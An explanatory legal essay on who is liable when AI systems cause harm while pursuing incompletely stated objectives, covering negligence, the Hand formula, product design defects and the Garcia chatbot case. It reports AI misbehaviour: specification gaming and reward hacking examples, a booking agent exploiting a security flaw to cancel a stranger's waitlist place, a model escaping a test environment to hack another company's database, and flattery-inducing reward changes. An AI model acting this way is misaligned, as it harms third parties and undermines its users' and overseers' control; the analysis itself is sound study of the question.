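# Legal Liability for Harm from Incompletely Stated AI Objectives

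## Incomplete objectives and the legal questions they raise

The goals that builders and users give artificial intelligence systems leave out most of what those people want. A manager who asks for less server downtime also wants the servers to stay secure, but rarely writes that down. These omissions are usually harmless, but sometimes a system causes harm while doing what someone told it to do. The injured person may then sue under tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) or product liability (the rules on defective goods), and in serious cases a prosecutor may bring charges under criminal law. Judges developed all three bodies of law long before machines could choose how to achieve a goal.

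### Where people write objectives

An objective is anything that specifies what an AI system should achieve. A typical commercial system has three places where an objective can be written, often by three different parties.

The developer, the company that builds the model, sets a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out behaviour and receives a score for it. This score is the objective, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Small changes to the score can matter a good deal. For an April 2025 update of ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the model's tendency to flatter users.

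The deployer, the business that puts the model to work, writes a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before anything a customer types. A system prompt might tell the model to answer billing questions and keep refunds low. The user then adds a task. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) allow for an objective that comes from the developer, the user or both. Anyone who writes an objective at any of these points is a specifier.

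The wording of an objective matters more for AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools over many steps, than for chatbots, whose output a person has to read and act on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by cyber security agencies from five countries, lists "accomplishing underspecified objectives" among the traits that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems. An underspecified objective omits limits or aims that its author would have wanted the system to respect. Customers use agents partly to avoid spelling everything out, so it is awkward to treat a short instruction as a fault in itself.

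### Why every objective is incomplete

The best-known demonstration of an incomplete objective is an experiment with the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers trained a program to maximise the score, which they assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

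Researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system satisfies an objective as stated but in a way its author did not want. When the objective is a training reward, they usually call it reward hacking.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that choosing better objectives would only partly prevent problems like the boat's, which one could blame on a poor choice of score. They borrowed the argument from the economics of contracts. In practice, nobody can write a complete contingent contract, which would state what each party must do, and what each receives, in every possible state of the world. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither party means it to hold if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

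The reasons contracts have gaps apply almost one for one to AI rewards. Neither contract drafters nor reward designers can think of every contingency. Drafting and engineering both cost money, so some people deliberately stop early. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify them, and some goals are useless as rewards because no known technique can make a system learn them. Parties also leave gaps to renegotiate once they know more, much as a developer may release a system now and revise its reward later.

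A judge would have reason to treat these explanations differently. Failing to imagine a remote contingency may be innocent, but skipping a cheap check to save money is close to what people ordinarily call carelessness. A developer who releases early and plans to fix problems later has chosen to take a risk that other people may bear in the meantime.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This complicates liability, because a careful person plans for predictable trouble, but it is hard to blame anyone for failing to avoid what is unavoidable. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, still reports fundamental limitations on specifying what a system should do, even for a single person with fixed preferences. It also judges that established methods, such as better prompting,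 adversarial testing and monitoring, could probably have prevented some recent incidents. So although nobody can close every gap, that does not excuse leaving open one that was easy to close.

The comparison with contracts weakens at two points. Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and custom supply the missing terms. The law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, has a similar device called implied authority, which lets agents do what they reasonably understand the task to require. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an assistant told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier, but one who spends $150 against a limit of $100 may have to pay the difference. Software cannot pay, so if it oversteps, the cost falls on a person or company behind it or stays with the victim. The second weakness is that a stranger hurt by an AI agent had no say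 in its objective, whereas a party hurt by a gap in a contract usually had a chance to negotiate the terms.

### Omission, misstatement and departure

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between what a designer wants a system to do, the objective the designer writes into it, and what the system does. Harm can arise when the written objective differs from what the designer wanted, or when the system's behaviour differs from the written objective. For legal purposes, it helps to divide the first kind of mismatch by whether the designer left something out or stated the wrong thing.

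*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an omission. Designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face. Height was a sensible thing to measure, but the designers also needed to require that the block stay upright and sit on the blue one. In a case like this, the parties would dispute whether a reasonable designer would have thought of that requirement and how burdensome it would have been to add.

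The boat race is closer to a misstatement, because points were the wrong target from the start. So is a résumé-screening tool developed by Amazon, which Rudner and Toner discuss. Its training favoured applicants who resembled past hires, and it learned to mark down résumés containing words such as "women's". In such cases, a claimant can point to the measure the author chose and compare it with others the author might have chosen.

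A departure occurs when a system is given an adequate instruction but does something else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Someone who wrote a clear prohibition has a good answer to an accusation of careless drafting, so attention moves to whoever built, tested or supervised the system.

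Whether an instruction was adequate depends on the system that receives it. Instructions that are enough for a human assistant may not be enough for software that lacks the assistant's sense of what is off limits. The system's capability also matters. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would miss. A request that is safe with one year's agent could therefore be risky with the next year's.

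An AI system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if it breaks down for reasons unrelated to that objective or if its owner uses it to do damage.

### The fitness-class booking

An Australian case from August 2026 shows how hard the sorting can be. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, which retells a report by the broadcaster ABC, a man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, to book his gym classes. The agent first offered him classes much further ahead than the gym's system was supposed to allow. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* says they were several weeks beyond the limit, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says months.

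Andrew then asked whether there was a way to move him up the waitlist for a sold-out class. The agent allegedly discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested the flaw by successfully cancelling the spot of the first person on the waitlist, then reported that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. When he told it to put the other customer back, it said it could not.

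Accounts differ on what the stranger lost. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the person lost a place in the class. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's message, which refers to a waitlist position, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also describes a removal from a waiting list, so the waitlist version is better supported. Either way, the harm was slight, and much less than in that summer's incidents at AI laboratories.

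Andrew omitted the condition "without touching anyone else's booking". He may never have considered that a gym's software would let one customer cancel another's booking. Six years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had described this sort of error using the example of an imagined traffic system whose designers wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

But Andrew had asked whether a way existed. A human assistant would probably have described the flaw and stopped there. On that reading, the instruction was good enough and the agent departed from it. The objective may also have been misstated earlier, in training, if the reward favoured finishing tasks over respecting limits, though nothing reported about the incident shows that this happened. The Australian Signals Directorate classed the episode as specification gaming. It listed ambiguous instructions, poorly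 enforced boundaries and exploitable software among the conditions that raise the risk of such behaviour. Those conditions could implicate the user, the agent's developer and the gym's software supplier.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their original instructions. That description fits the booking well enough, but it would be far too broad as a legal test, because an agent completing any task takes steps that nobody listed.

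### The legal terms

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone else. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out the elements, which the claimant must prove to be more likely true than not:

- **Duty:** the defendant had an obligation to take reasonable care toward the claimant. Modern courts define this broadly, and defendants seldom contest it.
- **Breach:** the defendant did less than a reasonably prudent person in that position would have done. The test is objective, so ignorance of a commonly used precaution is no excuse.
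- **Factual cause:** the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct.
- **Scope of liability, or proximate cause:** the injury came from the kind of risk that made the conduct careless. Much turns on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of this general kind. The exact way it came about need not have been foreseeable.
- **Injury:** the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises. Bodily harm and property damage qualify, while courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss.

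In the fitness-class case, the displaced customer would have to show that Andrew, the developer or the gym failed to take reasonable care, and that losing a place in a queue counts as an injury. If a court judged breach by how the request was written, it would be applying something like a reasonable-specifier standard, though no existing rule has that name.

Product liability focuses on the thing sold rather than the defendant's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle of a batch. A design defect affects every unit, and claimants often prove it by pointing to a safer, feasible alternative design. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or disclose a foreseeable risk. For the booking agent, a manufacturing defect would be a malfunction in one copy that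 did not occur in others, a design defect would be the ability to cancel a reservation without asking the user, and a warning defect would be a failure to disclose that the agent might exploit security flaws. Choi notes that courts now decide most product cases by standards of reasonableness close to negligence, and that it remains uncertain whether an AI system counts as a product if its maker continually revises it.

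Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause even when they took reasonable care. The traditional example is keeping a wild animal. Under such a rule, the displaced customer would not have to prove that anyone had worded the request or built the safeguards carelessly, and the parties would argue instead about who has to pay.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, as when an employer is liable for negligent acts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. If a court treated the agent as Andrew's employee, he might be liable even if he had worded his instructions carefully, provided that cancelling a stranger's reservation fell within the job he had given it. However, the doctrine requires a wrongdoer, and software is not a legal person.

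Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act, such as unauthorised access to a computer. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy. The lowest, negligence, still requires more than negligence in tort, because the defendant's conduct must depart grossly from reasonable care.

| State of mind | Meaning | Question in the fitness-class case |
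|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the forbidden result | Did the user want the agent to cancel a stranger's reservation? |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of it | Did he know that his request would lead to that? |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | Had the early bookings alerted him that the agent might exploit the system again, and did he ask anyway? |
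| Criminal negligence | Grossly failing to notice such a risk | If he did not notice the danger, was that a gross failure of attention? |

The user's attempt to have the reservation restored suggests that he did not want the result. It is weaker evidence of what he had noticed before he asked.

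## The case for ordinary negligence

Negligence needs less adjustment than any other body of law to cover a badly written objective. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). Ramakrishnan argues that it is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, because it governs every activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others. Product liability may also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Most scholars of AI and tort have nonetheless wanted to replace negligence, often with strict liability.

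The article concerns companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, and it does not single out objectives. But its account of how those companies work suggests why a negligence case could easily depend on an objective. Programmers used to specify a program's behaviour by hand. In a modern model, a training algorithm sets a vast array of numbers that are largely opaque even to the engineers. People still choose the training data, the reward, the system prompt and the safeguards. Those choices are conduct, and a jury can ask what a reasonable person in the same role would have chosen.

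Taking a risk is not in itself negligent. The AI governance group Fathom contrasts driving at night, which is risky but not necessarily negligent, with speeding at night on a winding residential road. Giving an AI agent a one-line task could resemble either, depending on what the agent can access and how easily the user could have added a limit.

### The Hand formula

To decide whether a defendant should have taken a precaution, courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how burdensome the precaution was. Judge Learned Hand put this into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. If P is the probability of harm, L the size of the loss and B the burden of the precaution, a defendant who omits the precaution is careless when

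B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is between the cost of one more precaution and how much it would reduce the expected loss.

A hypothetical company operates a booking agent like the one in the fitness-class case. The agent carries out 200,000 tasks a year, and 1 in 20,000 ends in a $30,000 loss to a third party (all figures here are invented). That makes ten expected losses a year, totaling $300,000. The company could add a rule to the system prompt against altering a stranger's booking and test whether the agent obeys it. This would cost $40,000 a year and prevent 80 percent of the losses, worth $240,000, so omitting it is careless.

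The company could also pay someone to approve every task. At $2 each, approvals would cost $400,000 a year and, with the limit in place, avert at most the remaining $60,000 in expected losses, so reasonable care does not require them. They would fail the test even without the limit, because $400,000 exceeds the entire expected loss. A narrower check might pass. Suppose 10,000 of the tasks involve changing an existing booking and account for three-quarters of the remaining loss. Requiring approval for only those tasks would cost $20,000 and avert up to $45,000.

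This formula suits objectives, which are always incomplete, because it requires only the limits that are worth their cost. The drawback is that people who are hurt despite those limits recover nothing from the company. In the example, such a loss would occur about once every two years even after the company had taken both worthwhile precautions.

The burden B includes lost benefits as well as money. A rule that stopped the agent from ever changing a booking would be easy to write, but customers would lose a useful service. Ramakrishnan gives much weight to such benefits, especially those that go to people other than the developer. He imagines a lawyer who tells a chatbot, truthfully, that he is researching AI liability, discusses how it might respond to a depressed person, and later uses information from the conversation to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer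 liable without fault, because the threat of liability would push developers to withdraw a valuable capability. A negligence court can count that loss as part of B.

### When nobody knows the probability

The example assumes that the company knows its failure rate. For a new agent it usually will not, and the calculation can make a guess look precise. One can test how much the guess matters by calculating the failure rate at which each precaution's cost equals the expected harm it prevents.

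| Precaution (invented figures) | Yearly cost | Loss averted at 1 failure in 20,000 | Worth its cost if failures are more common than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limit and testing | $40,000 | $240,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Approval of 10,000 booking changes, added to the limit | $20,000 | up to $45,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Approval of every task, added to the limit alone | $400,000 | up to $60,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

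A company that knows only that its failure rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 must still write the limit, but need not approve every task. Not knowing P is therefore a poor excuse for omitting a precaution that takes little effort. The uncertainty matters much more when deciding whether a burdensome precaution is required.

Testing only slowly narrows the range of plausible failure rates. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has a 95 percent chance of producing no failures. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a trial of that size with no failures rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 333. The company would need to run roughly 9,000 tasks without a failure to rule out rates above 1 in 3,000, and the result would hold only if the test tasks resembled real ones and the developer had not updated the model since.

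The average loss can also mislead. Ten $30,000 losses a year and one $3 million loss every ten years both average $300,000 a year, but the single large loss could bankrupt a small operator and leave the victim unpaid.

Another problem is that jurors estimate P after the harm has happened, perhaps years later. Fathom sympathizes with jurors who must decide whether a company chose reasonable tests a decade earlier, when the field was young, and doubts that the verdict would tell companies much about what to do by then. Ramakrishnan worries instead that liability discourages developers from investigating risks in the first place. If a company never measures its failure rate, it will have no record showing that the rate was high.

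Negligence law partly addresses this problem because investigation counts as a precaution, so a company that skips a cheap test may be careless for that reason alone. But a claimant must still reconstruct what the test would have found. Ramakrishnan accepts that changing liability rules cannot fully solve this, and he calls for regulation under which officials or neutral experts ensure that developers investigate their models before anyone is hurt.

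### Harm without a sale

Product liability depends on someone selling or distributing a product. Ramakrishnan's most distinctive argument for negligence is that AI developers can cause serious harm without doing either.

Internal deployment is the clearest case. Developers run their most powerful models inside their own companies, mainly to speed up AI research but also to test other models. Staff write the objectives for this work, and customers never see them. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how training with automated graders can reward a model for exploiting flaws in the grader. Companies told METR that they had seen models circumvent constraints and take reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. A company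 hacked in this way has bought nothing and may struggle to describe the model as a defective product, but it can still allege that the developer failed to take reasonable care in setting the task or containing the model.

Open-source release raises a similar difficulty. A developer that posts a model's weights online often sells nothing. It can no longer correct flaws it finds later, and anyone with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away. To be careful, it would therefore have to settle more before release than a developer that keeps the model on its own servers. Ramakrishnan also lists securing a model so poorly that thieves can take it, customising a release for one client, and giving a dangerous but non-defective model to someone unfit to have it. The customised release involves how someone wrote an objective, which has little to do with theft.

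In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer gives a university a copy of its model. The university negligently trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. The university is the second specifier here, and a fault rule makes it liable for the bad objective it wrote.

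Ramakrishnan does not think negligence settles how far a developer's duty should extend when other people misuse its model. Courts have sometimes refused to recognise any duty in comparable situations. For instance, they have held that car dealers need not check whether buyers have driving licences. Some people in the industry would extend that immunity to all general-purpose models and confine liability to specific applications built on them. He calls that position indefensible, though he expects courts to tailor the duty in many settings.

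### Money and distress

The worked example left out a serious obstacle, the duty of care. If the third party's $30,000 loss is purely financial, American courts will usually find that the company owed no such duty, so they will not reach the Hand calculation. Similar restrictions apply to claims for emotional injury.

Ramakrishnan gives two examples of what he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". In one, an AI sales agent defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent. In the other, a chatbot foreseeably engages an underage user in sexualised conversation, causing severe distress. Neither victim has a claim against anyone under existing negligence doctrine. A human who did the same things could be liable for an intentional tort such as deceit, but software cannot commit a tort.

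He would widen the duty by borrowing from other areas of law. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would break the criminal law or the law of intentional torts if the agents were legal persons. Liability would still depend on the developer's own fault. An agent's fraud would establish the kind of harm the developer had to guard against, but the claimant would still have to show that the developer had been careless in guarding against it.

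The fitness-class agent exploited a security flaw to cancel a stranger's reservation. A person who knowingly did the same might well have committed a computer crime, so the displaced customer could argue that the developer owed a duty. If the agent had instead mixed up two names, the customer would have lost the same place in the queue, but the argument would be much weaker. An honest mistake by a person is usually neither a crime nor an intentional tort.

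That distinction has a purpose, though it looks arbitrary from the victim's side. Courts restrict claims for financial loss partly because one error can spread through an economy and expose a defendant to unlimited claims. Conduct that resembles fraud or theft is rarer and easier to identify. Ramakrishnan also offers a broader version, in which developers must take care to prevent economic or emotional harm from behaviour that violates clear safety expectations. This would help more victims, but its boundary would be vaguer. Either version would be new law. He frames both as duties of developers, but the reasoning would extend to a deployer whose system prompt pushed an agent towards deceiving customers.

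### Proving carelessness from behaviour

A claimant who establishes a duty must still prove breach, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" that would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour alone, without expert testimony about how the developer trained or tested it. Negligence law already allows this inference for some accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The milder form of the proposal would permit the jury to draw the inference but not require it. A stronger form would make the defendant prove that it took reasonable care.

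He suggests several ways to define a malfunction: behaviour that would amount to a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates society's clear safety expectations, or behaviour that contravenes specific intentions the developer had or was negligent not to have. The intentions a developer was negligent not to have matter most for underspecified objectives. A developer who never thought about a particular limit had no specific intention about it, and could otherwise use that lack of thought to defend a careless omission. Asking which intentions the developer should have had removes that defence, and comes close to applying a reasonable-specifier standard.

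Jurors may treat any shocking output as proof of fault, but a model that handles millions of conversations may produce a few even when its developer has taken excellent precautions. The milder form lets the developer explain this, and it seems easier to defend while so little is known about normal failure rates.

Under existing law, many of these cases may already be able to reach a jury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a role-playing chatbot had drawn her son into a dependency that led to his suicide. According to Fathom, the court allowed her negligence claim to proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks and released the product anyway. Ramakrishnan treats the ruling as early evidence that victims of egregious behaviour can find enough proof. He worries that the cost and uncertainty of finding it can reduce settlements or deter people from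 suing. The defendants agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have involved.

### Support from official and professional bodies

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, has taken a broadly similar view of English law. Its final legal statement on non-deliberate harm from AI, issued after a public consultation, is an opinion about what courts would decide and does not bind them. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects contracts to allocate most losses between businesses, with negligence as the main framework where no contract does so. It sees no conceptual reason why negligence principles should not apply to AI, and expects judges to extend them case by case.

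The statement gives the standard of care more content than American discussions usually do. Professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate a new AI system before relying on it or fail to oversee its outputs. They may also be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, and occasionally for not using AI at all, as when a radiologist forgoes a tool that would have detected a cancer. A duty to instruct a system carefully would be a small extension of these duties to choose and supervise it well.

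Developers of foundation models are less exposed to liability. The Taskforce thinks they are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. It says it is "not impossible" for a developer to be liable for creating a source of danger if it builds a system without suitable safeguards, knowing what misuse could do, but it expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife.

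A claim for deceit requires a human state of mind, but the Taskforce says this requirement can be met even if nobody reviewed the particular false statement, provided people were sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment. A company could therefore face a deceit claim over the objective it gave a chatbot. The Taskforce also concedes that when agents work out their own sub-tasks with minimal human input, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law. This concession is a reason to rely less on the more confident parts of the Taskforce's statement.

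The American Law Institute, a private US body of judges, practitioners and academics, began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. Courts often cite the Institute's summaries of the law. Mark Geistfeld of New York University is the project's reporter, or lead drafter. The Institute chose to write Principles, which recommend rules, rather than a Restatement, which draws rules from decided cases, because there are still few AI cases. Such projects usually take several years of drafting before members vote on a text, and courts don't have to follow even an approved text.

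Congress has considered using the language of negligence for a different purpose, the federal regulation of advanced AI. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that senators were negotiating a bill to create a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and states could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks. Three days later, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send in government auditors. What would count as reasonable remained unclear.

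This duty would differ from the one in tort because an official could enforce it before any harm occurred. That would address Ramakrishnan's complaint that liability comes too late, but it would do nothing for someone whose agent-made booking went wrong, and the reports do not mention damages for victims. The ban on state enforcement could matter more to victims, because negligence is mostly state law. Whether the ban would apply to private lawsuits over the same risks depends on wording that the negotiators had not released by September 14, when Stan (2026) described the proposal in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

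The talks then stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said senators lacked bipartisan agreement and any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election. President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, saying that existing powers were adequate. The bill shows that legislators find a duty of reasonable care attractive, but it has not changed the law.

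### Selbst's objection

All of this assumes that the people who use AI can meaningfully take care. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that often they cannot. He would like negligence law to keep holding users responsible, and he worries that product liability would let a professional shed a duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". But he thinks people injured through the use of AI will regularly go without compensation, for reasons fundamental to negligence law.

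Selbst writes about decision-assistance tools, which make recommendations for a person to act on, such as software that advises a doctor on treatment. These tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot, but for the same reason the doctor may be unable to tell a brilliant recommendation from a mistaken one. A doctor is negligent only if greater care could have prevented the harm, so if no reasonable doctor could have spotted the error, the patient's negligence claim fails. Errors that used to be someone's fault become a statistically certain result of using the technology. Selbst adds that people have limited capacity to monitor machines, that AI brings new security vulnerabilities into decisions that previously involved no software, and that its errors may affect some groups more than others.

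The objection has less force against someone who writes an objective than against someone who uses a recommendation. A doctor must decide whether a single output is wrong. Someone configuring an agent decides in advance what it may do across thousands of tasks, and a rough failure rate is enough for that decision. The booking company in the worked example cannot predict which task will go wrong, but it can see that a $40,000 limit is worth buying. It also doesn't need to understand the model's reasoning to write a rule against altering a stranger's reservation. Where the disputed failure is an omitted limit, a court can judge the writer's care by looking at what they wrote and what they tested.

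Selbst's point about human capacity supports part of the Hand calculation. A person who approves 200,000 tasks a year will soon approve them without much thought, so universal approval is worth even less than the example assumed. The same point is a reason not to rely too heavily on the UK Taskforce's demand for human oversight. An operator should get little credit for adding a reviewer who could not realistically catch the error.

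Selbst also doubts that negligence law will adapt to AI as it adapted to earlier technologies, because companies are secretive, uses vary and the systems change quickly. The malfunction doctrine would ease the problem of secrecy by letting claimants base their case on the system's behaviour alone. He proposes legislation requiring AI to be interpretable and transparent, which would help courts judge both users and developers. The pace of change is a harder problem, because by the time a court has decided what care one generation of agents required, users will have moved on to another. Simple precautions, such as limiting an agent's access, are nonetheless likely to stay relevant longer than technical ones.

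Negligence law does not adequately address uneven harm. The Hand formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them, so an operator could take every worthwhile precaution and still leave one group of customers with most of the remaining errors. Discrimination law might help some of those customers. Negligence law also does not compensate people whose injuries no reasonable precaution would have prevented. They can instead sue whoever chose the training reward or decided that the tool was ready for use, but those defendants may also have taken reasonable care.

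## The case for treating the objective as part of a product's design

A person hurt by an AI system whose makers all took reasonable care has no negligence claim, but may have a product liability claim. On one view, a reward or standing instruction built into a system is a design choice, like the position of a car's fuel tank. If that choice makes the system unreasonably dangerous, the maker is liable, and how carefully the staff thought about it matters much less.

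This view has supporters in legislatures and among claimants' lawyers. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the American senator Josh Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The personal-injury lawyer Lem Garcia (2026), in *Beyond the warning label*, describes a similar strategy in social media lawsuits, where claimants attack the way a platform works instead of the content on it. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes further, and its recitals (explanatory paragraphs) call liability without fault the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technological production.

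A training reward resembles a design because it affects every copy of the model, and the developer chooses it before release and can compare it with alternatives. Specification gaming is harder to classify as a manufacturing defect, since a model that games its reward has usually followed a design that left something out. A claimant might still prefer that classification, because makers are liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were. The claimant would have a better argument for it if the developer had published a description of how the model should behave and the model did something else.

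### A reasonable alternative design

The best-known American test for design defects is in section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. In applying this test, which they call a risk-utility test, courts weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the alternative's cost and any loss of usefulness. They also consider warnings and what users expected. A claimant therefore has to show what safer design the maker should have sold, as well as the harm the AI agent caused.

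For the agent that cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waitlist, there are at least three candidates.

| Alternative design | Change to the agent | What the claimant would need to show | The maker's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reward | Training penalises completing a task by exploiting a security flaw | A model trained this way would have left the reservation alone | It would do legitimate tasks worse, or game the new reward |
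| Added constraint | Instructions or software controls bar changes to other people's bookings | The agent would have obeyed, or the controls would have stopped it | Too many reasonable requests would fail |
| Confirmation step | The agent asks before cancelling anything | The user would have refused | Users approve such requests without reading them |

The confirmation step is probably the easiest to prove, because an expert can add it to a copy of the agent and rerun the task. The user's attempt to restore the reservation also suggests that he would have refused to confirm.

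It is much harder to prove that a different reward would have prevented the harm than to prove the same of a physical change. In a car case, an engineer can build a prototype with the fuel tank moved. An expert in an AI case might have to retrain a large model, which few claimants could afford, and the new model could differ from the old one in many other ways. Even in the simple boat-racing experiment, the researchers could have rewarded finishing the race, but they would have had to train the program again to find out whether it would discover another shortcut.

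Sometimes the maker has already built the alternative design. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version. Anyone injured because of the update could have pointed to that version as a feasible design that OpenAI had offered only days before. A fix developed after the injury is less useful as evidence because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars claimants from using it to prove a defect, although they may use it to show that a fix was feasible if the maker disputes that.

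### Consumer expectations and warnings

An older test treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California claimants can use either this test or a comparison of risks and benefits. If they choose the comparison, they have to show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This would help someone injured by an AI system, because the maker holds the training records. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the Restatement's approach in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test, so claimants there do not have to prove an alternative design.

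The expectations test suits the booking case. Few people expect a scheduling assistant to cancel a stranger's reservation, and a jury can recognise that without hearing about reward signals. But expectations of AI agents are still forming, and people may come to expect less of them if misbehaviour becomes common. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court also limited the test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. That might include a cancelled booking but would exclude a dispute about how a developer weighted two reward signals.

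A failure-to-warn claim would fit the booking case less well. A warning that the agent may exploit security flaws could help the user word his request, but it would not help the stranger on the waitlist, who would never see it. The Restatement generally requires a maker to adopt a safer design, rather than rely on a warning, when it can reasonably do so. Garcia compares relying on a disclosure in the terms of service to putting a "please drive carefully" sticker on a car whose accelerator sticks.

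### *Garcia* and the meaning of "product"

These tests apply only to products. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and includes other items if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Software could fall inside or outside this definition. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, even when a claimant blames a video game for inspiring a killing.

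The leading ruling on chatbots is *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, in which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on 21 May 2025. Garcia's 14-year-old son had used the Character A.I. app for about ten months before he killed himself. The defendants argued that the app was a service. The judge separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. In the latter, she said that the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material.

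The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She drew on an earlier Florida decision about a Lyft app that had allegedly distracted a driver, and reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

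Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending design-focused analysis from social media to AI. That conclusion relies heavily on one trial judge's decision, which assumed that the allegations were true. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could test the allegations or an appeals court could review the ruling.

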